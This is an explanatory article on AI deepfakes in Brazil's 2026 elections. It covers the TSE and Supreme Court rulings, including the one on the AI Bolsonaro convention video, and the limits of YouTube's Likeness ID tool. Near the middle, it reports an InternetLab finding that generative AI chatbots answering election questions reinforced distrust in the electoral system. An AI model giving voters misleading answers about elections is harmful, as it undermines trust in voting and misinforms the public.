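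Nunes Marques, Mendonça and Antonio Carlos Ferreira voted with the majority on the convention video in September, and all three had joined the unanimous Leitão ruling in May. The two decisions are just about compatible, since the court can require a video to look real without requiring proof that it could mislead voters, which the May ruling said was unnecessary. But the September test is very close to the argument Leitão lost. If his video was as crude as his lawyers claimed, the same post might now need only an AI label.

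The new definition also brings the court closer to YouTube, which looks for realism too. They may still disagree about realistic videos that carry a label. Mendonça found the football players realistic, yet was willing to let Farias repost them with a notice. Floriano de Azevedo Marques agreed that the post should come down but thought it also broke the deepfake ban, in which case adding a label would not make it permissible.

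The 1 September test doesn't clearly settle how the court would treat a labelled, lifelike avatar of a rival. A prominent notice can prevent a false impression of authenticity, the concern in Mendonça's proposal, but the images remain just as realistic. A campaign that published such an avatar would therefore be taking a serious legal risk, even though the label would help it under YouTube's rules.

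The court and YouTube could disagree most clearly in the last days of the campaign. The comedy channel's labelled song about Teresa Vidal could count as a deepfake under the May ruling, but probably not under the September definition, because nobody would take it for a real recording. The channel posts it on Friday 2 October, during the blackout. The song would probably have been legal two days earlier, but if the electoral court applied the blackout to a comedian, it could order the song's removal while YouTube refused to take it down.

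### When the person shown agrees, or doesn't exist

Jair Bolsonaro's consent mattered a great deal to Supreme Court judge Alexandre de Moraes, though less to the TSE. The former president was sentenced to 27 years and three months for a coup plot after his 2022 defeat, according to The Brazilian Report's *An AI Bolsonaro tests Brazil's election courts*. Moraes, who oversaw the sentence, had barred him from using social media, even through other people. The avatar at the convention told delegates that he was "imprisoned and silenced by an arbitrary decision" and asked them to welcome Flávio as their candidate.

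Moraes gave Bolsonaro's lawyers 48 hours to say whether he had authorised the video. If he had, Moraes warned, Bolsonaro could lose house arrest and go back to prison. If he hadn't, his son and the PL might have made an illegal deepfake.

The lawyers said he hadn't, according to *Uso de IA na disputa divide STF e TSE* (Souza, 2026). They pointed out that his visits had been suspended since 17 July and that Flávio was barred from seeing him for 90 days. They added that his sons had used his public image for years without his objecting.

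José Jance Marques, a lawyer who researches AI at the University of Brasília, doubted that anyone could have made the video without Bolsonaro's participation because, he said, the main avatar services require the person to read out phrases and codes in a live check. This is good evidence only if the PL used one of those services.

Moraes's order described a deepfake as synthetic content that links someone to a candidate or cause without their express permission. The TSE's rule bans deepfakes "even with authorization". Whether Bolsonaro had breached the terms of his sentence could therefore depend on consent, but consent couldn't make a banned advert legal.

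Nunes Marques took a more relaxed view of AI and had already told the press that its use shouldn't be criminalised. When the case came before the TSE, he acknowledged that the PL had streamed the convention on YouTube but treated it as a closed event for party members, according to Abrão's *TSE forma maioria para não punir Flávio por vídeo de Bolsonaro* (2026). In his view, a message of support to members wasn't necessarily advertising aimed at voters. TVT News' *TSE forma maioria para não punir Flávio Bolsonaro* (2026) reported that he also found no explicit request for votes.

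Mendonça, Dias Toffoli and Ferreira joined him, forming a four-to-three majority over Cueva, Azevedo Marques and Estela Aranha. According to TVT News, the dissenters thought the AI manipulation should count whether or not the speaker explicitly asked for votes. TVT News says the court refused to impose a fine, while Meio News says it refused an urgent request, but on either account it did not punish the video's makers that day.

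The majority's distinction is hard to apply to a public stream. Anyone could watch it, and the avatar said that Brazil's future was "Flávio Bolsonaro president", which works at least as well on voters as on delegates. Under the ruling, streaming doesn't automatically turn a convention speech into electoral advertising, but judges must still look at its content, language, audience and context. If the PL had used the same speech in a campaign advert in September, the advert would probably have been illegal, even with a label and the former president's consent.

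The Federação Brasil da Esperança, an alliance of Lula's Workers' Party (PT) and two smaller parties, filed the complaint with the TSE. The alliance could not have used Likeness ID, because the fake face was Bolsonaro's and only he or someone acting for him could have asked YouTube to remove the video.

Bolsonaro would have had a fairly good case for asking YouTube to remove the video. It was made to reproduce his face and voice, it showed him endorsing a candidate, and his lawyers denied that he had approved it. The AI watermark and the obvious public interest would have counted against removal. YouTube might therefore have taken down a video that the TSE allowed, but he had no evident reason to request removal. A false endorsement that pleases the person shown can still mislead voters and harm an opponent, but YouTube's privacy process gives neither the voters nor the opponent a way to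 object.

Some fakes depict invented people, so nobody can enrol the face or claim a violation of privacy. In July the regional court in Alagoas ordered the removal of a post in which an AI-generated "grandma of the backlands" urged people to vote for the politician JHC, according to Gullino (2026), in *Justiça Eleitoral barra personagem criada por IA*. Even after the September ruling, the TSE's definition covers invented people who look real enough.

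A candidate may also be unable to complain to YouTube when a deepfake shows a relative. On 22 September, Tarde's *TSE manda apagar vídeo de Flávio Bolsonaro que associa Lulinha a desvios* (2026) reported that the TSE had ordered Flávio Bolsonaro to delete a deepfake linking Lula's son, known as Lulinha, to the diversion of money from the social security agency, or face a fine. Lulinha could have enrolled in Likeness ID like any other adult, but YouTube doesn't normally accept a privacy complaint from a father on behalf of an adult son. An electoral court, however, can consider the damage to the father's campaign.

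### Protecting voters or suppressing jokes?

Azevedo Marques made the strongest argument for a strict ban in his separate vote on the football video. In his view, a video is false if it makes people appear to say things they never said, even when the words flatter them. He argued that elections should rest on what people really said and did, so it shouldn't matter whether a fake would fool anyone.

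A strict rule is also easier to enforce quickly, because a judge with a few hours to decide doesn't have to estimate how many voters would realize a video is fake. And a joke can stop looking like one as it spreads, as the eight-second clip from Vidal's song would.

The argument against the ban is that it applies whether or not a video is deceptive, so it treats a silly video of Tom Cruise much like a forged confession. Leitão's lawyers cited a Supreme Court decision, ADI 4.451, that protects satirical, exaggerated and humorous speech as well as truthful speech. Flávio Bolsonaro's lawyers made a related point, calling the convention avatar a "technological puppet" and comparing it to the masks and paper dolls long used in campaigns. The comparison is weak for that video because a paper mask doesn't speak in the former president's voice, but it is much better for a cartoon.

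We can learn little from the 2026 cases about how a strict ban would affect comedians, because politicians or their parties were behind most of the disputed content, and often behind the parodies too. In June the PT's federation filed a complaint about a *Top Gun* parody, shared by Flávio Bolsonaro, that associated the PT with organised crime, according to the OECD's *AI-Generated Deepfake Video Sparks Legal Action in Brazilian Election* (2026). A presidential candidate with lawyers and an advertising budget needs less protection than someone making sketches at home, and a campaign's attack advert can be harmful even if it is funny.

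The TSE still ordered removals despite the narrower definition. By 14 September the court had taken down more than 40 items in the legal fight between the Lula and Flávio Bolsonaro campaigns, according to Sputnik Brasil's *Mídia* (2026), which relayed another outlet's report. The total included unproven criminal accusations and adverts that broke other rules, so it isn't a count of deepfakes. The order about Lulinha came eight days later, and Nunes Marques was still suspending posts with artificial content four days before the run-off.

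Even without the deepfake ban, the court could order humorous videos removed. On 23 September, Jornal de Brasília's *TSE manda Zema retirar clipe de jingle que mostra Lula e ministros* (2026) reported an urgent order to remove a campaign jingle video that showed Lula and Supreme Court judges in jail. Lula's coalition had asked for the order, which covered posts by the candidate Romeu Zema and his running mate, Eduardo Girão. On YouTube, a likeness request would depend first on whether the clip used altered or synthetic faces. If it did, Lula could have complained about his own face, but the clip would have had a good chance of staying up as musical satire of a sitting president.

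The realism test seems better than the strict ban. Most of the content it allows would fool few voters, and the labelling rule still applies to it. The September ruling is weaker on the convention. The avatar was a lifelike endorsement, not a joke, so allowing it did little for political humour and let parties show voters a realistic fake before the official campaign began.

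## Which fakes of the 2026 campaign could the tool reach, and what did it catch?

By early December 2026, neither Google nor the TSE was known to have reported how many candidates had enrolled in Likeness ID. Web and news searches, including one limited to coverage after the first round, found no Brazilian figures for enrolments, matches, removal requests or removals. Google or the TSE may have published a figure on its own site that the press did not report.

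### Does Google have to report the results?

The next likely occasion for a figure is 19 December, when platforms' final reports to the court are due. Under Ordinance 463, the TSE requires each report to include at least:

- the final result for every target in the compliance plan;
- the number of proactive moderation measures, by category;
- the cases sent to independent fact-checkers;
- the networks of fake accounts the platform broke up;
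- the weaknesses it found and how it corrected them;
- technical failures, security incidents and major changes to its features.

Google could fill in this whole list without reporting any figures for Likeness ID. It set no target for the tool, and the ordinance describes proactive moderation as action on the platform's own initiative, so a video that YouTube removes after a candidate complains may not count.

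Google may still have to publish an overall figure, because the ordinance requires one for each measure and doesn't let a platform keep an entire measure confidential.

Until Google publishes such figures, the best available evidence is the AI content that journalists, researchers and judges found during the campaign. It shows which fakes the tool could have caught, but not whether the tool caught them.

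### What did people find during the campaign?

A fake can appear on a candidate's review list only if it is a new YouTube video showing the real face of someone who has already enrolled. Most of the best-documented AI content of 2026 fails at least one of these conditions.

The AI-made voters on TikTok are the clearest example. *Eleitores gerados por IA fazem campanha no TikTok* (Bortolon, 2026), published on 24 August, reports on an investigation by the fact-checking organisation Aos Fatos into videos of AI-generated people declaring their vote for president. The videos had 7.4 million views. In one, a reporter asks several young people whom they will vote for, and all of them choose Lula. Some mention their humble origins, and others hope for more opportunities. In another, an elderly woman tells an interviewer that she will vote for Flávio Bolsonaro because Brazil needs real political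 renewal.

Nunes Marques put the electorate at 158 million in June, according to The Brazilian Report's *Chief electoral justice puts AI on notice* (2026). Even if every view came from a different voter, the videos would have reached less than 5% of the electorate:

7.4 million ÷ 158 million ≈ 4.7%

The true share was probably lower, because people watch clips more than once and some viewers can't vote. But the figure covers only the videos Aos Fatos found on one platform, six weeks before the first round.

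Likeness ID could not have found these videos even on YouTube, because nobody can enrol the face of a person who doesn't exist. Other YouTube rules might apply. The spam policy, as Google described it to the court, prohibits using AI to mass-produce similar videos with trivial changes, so a channel posting fifty near-identical street interviews would probably break it. A single well-made interview might only need an AI label.

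Fake celebrity endorsements use real people's faces, but usually not the candidates'. In August 2025, deepfakes on TikTok showed Cristiano Ronaldo, Lionel Messi and the actress Bruna Marquezine backing Lula for 2026, according to the AI-generated summary in the OECD's *Deepfake Videos on TikTok Falsely Show Celebrities Endorsing Lula for 2026 Election* (2025). If someone had copied these videos to YouTube, the tool could have alerted any of the three celebrities who had enrolled, but it would not have alerted Lula's opponents, who had more reason to object.

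Other fakes did show politicians. The football match with Flávio Bolsonaro on the losing side appeared on Instagram on 13 June, and the PL streamed its AI version of Jair Bolsonaro on YouTube on 25 July. The convention video is therefore the most likely match among the well-known cases. But both videos came out before 26 August, when the court and Google began urging candidates to enrol, and the tool doesn't search videos uploaded before a person enrols. To get an alert about either one, a politician would have had to enrol earlier, without the court's encouragement.

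According to PPC Land's *YouTube expands likeness detection to politicians and journalists*, the tool would also have missed a cloned voice with no face in the picture, leaving the candidate only the ordinary privacy complaint.

The court's July agreement did include a company closer to the source of such fakes. *TSE e big techs se unem para combater fake News* (Contado, 2026) lists ElevenLabs, which makes voice-generation software, among the companies that joined, along with the AI developers OpenAI and Anthropic. A voice company can try to stop customers from cloning a candidate's voice, but it has no control over fakes made with other software.

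### What about advertisements and chatbots?

The investigative news outlet Agência Pública monitored platforms on the day of the first round. *Plataformas mantêm anúncios e recomendações políticas irregulares no dia da votação* (Melo, 2026) reported on 6 October that platforms were still running irregular political adverts and recommendations that day. Some scam adverts imitated the TSE and told people they could vote online.

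These adverts could do serious harm, since someone who believes they have voted online may not go to a polling station. A face search would find one only if the person shown, such as a judge, had enrolled. The better defence is to check the claim itself. YouTube already prohibits false information about how to vote, and Google's plan gives the example of telling people to vote by text message. YouTube also prohibits videos that impersonate government bodies to steal personal data.

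Irregular political advertising was a problem before generative AI became common in campaigns. NetLab UFRJ, a research laboratory at the Federal University of Rio de Janeiro, studied TikTok adverts promoting candidates in São Paulo's 2024 municipal elections. It described a parallel market in political advertising that operated outside the law and the platforms' policies. Many such adverts need no AI, so even a perfect deepfake detector would miss most of this market.

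Chatbot answers are even further from the tool's reach, because they are written text with no face to check, in private chats that YouTube has no access to. In *Plataformas de IA generativa têm reforçado desconfiança no sistema eleitoral, diz estudo*, Mori (2026) reported that InternetLab, a Brazilian research centre, studied how generative AI tools respond to requests about the 2026 elections and found that they had reinforced distrust in the electoral system.

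| AI content | Example | Could Likeness ID find it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A politician's face on YouTube | AI Jair Bolsonaro at the PL convention | Possibly, if he had enrolled beforehand |
| A politician's face on another platform | The football match on Instagram | Only if someone posted a new copy on YouTube |
| A celebrity's face | Ronaldo and Messi endorsing Lula on TikTok | Only a YouTube copy, and only for the celebrity |
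| A cloned voice without a face | A fake confession over a blank screen | No |
| An invented person | AI-made voters on TikTok | No |
| A scam advert | Adverts imitating the TSE | Only if it showed an enrolled person on YouTube |
| A private message | A deepfake in a family WhatsApp group | No |
| A chatbot's answer | False claims about voting machines | No |

We can't tell from the table what share of the campaign's fakes the tool could reach. Aos Fatos found its AI voters on TikTok because it was looking there, and the court cases came from politicians who had the money and motivation to sue. A similar investigation of YouTube might have found many fake candidates. Still, the examples show that a candidate with an empty list in YouTube Studio could easily be the subject of a popular fake elsewhere.

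Court caseloads don't provide the missing count either. Meio News' *TSE bate recorde com 804 ações na reta final do 2º turno* (22 October 2026) reported that the TSE had a record 804 cases late in the run-off campaign, but these covered all kinds of disputes. The report named deepfakes and the campaigns' use of WhatsApp channels as challenges for the court.

### Was AI content different in 2024?

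The flood of convincing AI-generated lies that many people feared before the 2024 municipal elections did not appear, at least in the content researchers could see. Data Privacy Brasil's *AI in the 2024 brazilian elections* (2024) found some harmful deepfakes but concluded that their spread and impact were limited.

Data Privacy Brasil's examples included an obviously manipulated video of Bruno Reis, a candidate for mayor of Salvador, dancing. Reis posted it himself. The video broke the TSE's deepfake ban, but it was hard to see as harmful because it imitated only him. The organisation also cited research by Aos Fatos showing that candidates who used AI in their adverts on Meta's platforms used it mainly to make jingles.

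Likeness ID would have made little difference to either, because a jingle has no face to match and Reis had no reason to complain about his own video. YouTube was also still developing the tool.

A study by the communication school of the Getulio Vargas Foundation, a Brazilian university and research institution, similarly found that most of the AI content that gained traction was satirical and easy to identify, according to The Brazilian Report's *Once a trailblazer in electoral AI rules, Brazil is now falling behind* (2026).

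This evidence is reassuring, but it has an obvious weakness, because researchers can more easily count AI videos that look like AI. If a convincing fake had spread in 2024 without anyone recognising it, the studies might have missed it or counted it as real footage. Municipal campaigns also take place in thousands of towns, where a false recording of a mayoral candidate could circulate in local WhatsApp groups without a researcher hearing it.

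The weakness matters more as the technology improves. Carla Rodrigues, who coordinates work on digital platforms at Data Privacy Brasil, told The Brazilian Report before the 2026 vote that users could no longer easily detect AI. The outlet also reported that by June 2026, campaigns were using generative AI to promote their own candidates and attack opponents.

The problem had changed since Reis's dance, which was a joke about a man everyone could recognise. The AI voters' interviews imitate public support, and they work best if viewers take the voters for real people with their own opinions. No public figure has a personal reason to object to the interviews, so a tool that protects individuals from impersonation is a poor fit.

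These sources don't support any particular estimate of growth in deceptive AI content, because the 2024 studies looked at a wide range of content, while Aos Fatos investigated one format on one platform. The sharp rise in court decisions about deepfakes in 2026 could reflect more fakes, but also stricter rules and campaigns that were quicker to sue.

### Are women the main victims?

At the August launch, Google Brasil's Fábio Coelho said women are usually the main victims of attacks on a person's image during elections. The Brazilian Report wrote that women candidates were the primary targets of sexually explicit deepfakes in the 2024 elections, which supports his claim for that kind of attack.

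His broader claim is harder to assess. Most of the best-known fakes of 2026 showed men, including Flávio Bolsonaro, his father and Lula's son, but this may reflect which cases the national press covered. Both candidates in the presidential run-off were men, and a woman running for a state legislature might prefer not to publicise a fake nude of herself by going to court.

A simple count of victims would also understate the risk to women if fewer women ran. Brazilian law requires parties to reserve at least 30% of the places on their lists for legislative elections for each sex, and women have long been a minority of candidates. Suppose that 300 women and 600 men run, and that fakes target 50 of each:

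- women: 50 ÷ 300 ≈ 17%
- men: 50 ÷ 600 ≈ 8%

Half the victims are men, but a woman is twice as likely to be targeted. To test Coelho's claim properly, researchers would need to know how many candidates of each sex ran, how many of each were targeted and with what type of fake.

Even if Coelho is right about the victims, Likeness ID is unlikely to help much with the form of abuse for which the evidence is strongest. Google told the court that YouTube bans all sexual videos, even those that are lawful elsewhere. Someone who makes a pornographic deepfake of a candidate is therefore more likely to share it on a pornography site or a messaging app than on YouTube.

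The tool could still find a non-explicit clip on YouTube that advertises the full video on another site. YouTube prohibits links to pornography, so the candidate would have a second reason to ask for the clip's removal.

Google Search may be more useful to her. Google says it can remove explicit personal images and fake, non-consensual pornography from its results. The video stays on the original site, but people who search for her name are less likely to find it.

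The TSE also tried to prevent such material from being made. Its 2026 rules prohibit AI systems from creating or altering images to show a candidate nude or in a sexual scene, according to *Inteligência Artificial*, Meta's guide to using AI on Facebook and Instagram during the elections. A company can build that restriction into its own chatbot or image generator, but it can't enforce it on a model that someone has downloaded and runs on their own computer.

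Coelho's argument works better for attacks that aren't sexual. If someone posted a realistic deepfake on YouTube of a candidate slurring her words or insulting voters, Likeness ID could alert her early and give her a good basis for a removal request.

### Did other platforms offer a similar tool?

Meta's guide doesn't mention a face-matching tool for candidates, although the company may have had one that the guide leaves out. The measures it does describe are aimed at AI content in general:

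- Meta automatically adds an "AI info" label to some content, including material made with other companies' tools when it detects signs of AI.
- Political advertisers must declare realistic images, video or audio that they created or altered digitally. Meta rejects the advert if it finds they haven't complied, and may penalise repeat offenders.
- Meta won't run an advert that its independent fact-checking partners have rated false, altered, partly false or missing context.

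These measures could stop some fakes that Likeness ID would miss. A fact-checker can rate a video that uses an invented voter or a cloned voice, and a label warns everyone who sees the post. But none of them alerts a candidate when her face appears in a stranger's video. On Instagram, her team would have to find the fake or wait for someone else to report it.

Fact-checkers also have limited time. They are likely to start with a viral video about a presidential candidate and may never see a fake about a state candidate. An automatic search can, at least in principle, look for both candidates' faces equally thoroughly.

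The court had doubts about how Meta's rules worked in practice. The coalition Brasil Pronto pra Mais brought a case against Facebook over unlabelled synthetic content, suspected networks of fake profiles and political adverts, among other things. The judges backed an urgent order with 17 measures, to be carried out by the end of the run-off. In his opinion in TSE's *Representação nº 0602746-69.2026.6.00.0000* (2026), Marco Aurélio Bellizze, the judge in charge, later described the company's compliance as partial and late.

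Messaging apps are harder to search. WhatsApp encrypts private messages and can't read them in transit, so a face search on its servers wouldn't work. Telegram limited the measures in its compliance plan to the app's public functions. A tool like Likeness ID could in principle scan public channels, but searching private chats would mean scanning messages on people's phones, a far greater privacy problem than scanning YouTube uploads.

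A comparable tool would probably have been most useful on TikTok in 2026, given the fakes that Aos Fatos and the OECD recorded there. It would have been more help to Ronaldo and Messi than to people worried about the AI-generated voters.

### What would a low number mean?

If Google reported in December that Likeness ID had found nine deepfakes of Brazilian candidates, readers couldn't tell from that number alone whether the campaign had few deepfakes or the tool had missed many.

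The number of fakes the tool finds depends on how many fakes of candidates appear on YouTube, what share of them show people who have enrolled, and what share of those the tool detects. The invented figures below show how very different combinations of these factors can produce the same result.

| Explanation | Fakes on YouTube | Share showing enrolled candidates | Share detected | Fakes found |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
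| There were few fakes | 20 | 50% | 90% | 9 |
| The wrong people enrolled, or too few | 200 | 5% | 90% | 9 |
| The tool missed most of them | 200 | 50% | 9% | 9 |

In the first case, the tool missed one fake of an enrolled candidate, and ten more showed people who hadn't signed up. In the other two, the tool didn't catch 191 fakes. The court would need to respond differently in each case, because it could fix low enrolment with an earlier sign-up campaign, but only YouTube could fix poor detection.

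An enrolment total would help to separate these explanations, but it could mislead. The tool might cover most of the fakes if only 5% of candidates enrolled but they included everyone running for president or governor, and few if half enrolled but nearly all were little-known candidates for state legislatures. Google would need to break the total down by office, and a breakdown by sex would help to test Coelho's claim. Enrolment dates also matter because the tool checks only new uploads.

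Detection is harder to measure, because nobody can count the fakes that everyone missed. A controlled test could estimate the detection rate. Volunteers who aren't candidates could enrol and let researchers make 100 deepfakes of them in different styles. The researchers would then upload these as unlisted videos and count how many the tool reports. The rate for real campaign fakes could be lower, because people trying to deceive voters may also try to evade detection.

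Another approach uses fakes that people found independently. Suppose fact-checkers and courts identified 40 YouTube deepfakes of enrolled candidates, and the tool had found 30 of them. That suggests a detection rate of 75%. If the tool found 60 confirmed fakes in total, researchers could estimate how many existed:

60 × 40 ÷ 30 = 80

Ecologists use the same method to estimate animal populations from two rounds of trapping. The method assumes that fakes found by one group are no more likely than other fakes to be found by the other group. That assumption is doubtful here, because a clear, popular video of a famous politician is easy for both groups to find. The real number of fakes would therefore probably be higher than 80, and the tool's detection rate lower than 75%.

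Google's compliance duties don't require this kind of test. Under Ordinance 463, platforms must explain how they measure the quality of detection for content they remove on their own initiative, including false positives and identical copies that return after removal. Neither measure would reveal a fake that the system never detected. Lawsuits are unlikely to produce such a test either, because the usual election complaint follows a fast procedure that doesn't allow expert examinations or complex technical evidence, as Bellizze pointed out in the Facebook case.

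A high number would need just as much care to interpret. If Google reported 10,000 matches, most could be ordinary television clips. The number of removal requests would be more informative, but candidates may complain about satire or genuine footage, and YouTube may refuse. Even a count of removals would show little about the effect on voters without the time each one took and the views the video had by then. A fake that YouTube took down after an hour and 200 views, a success for the tool, would add the same amount to the total as one it took down on Monday 5 October after a weekend of sharing.
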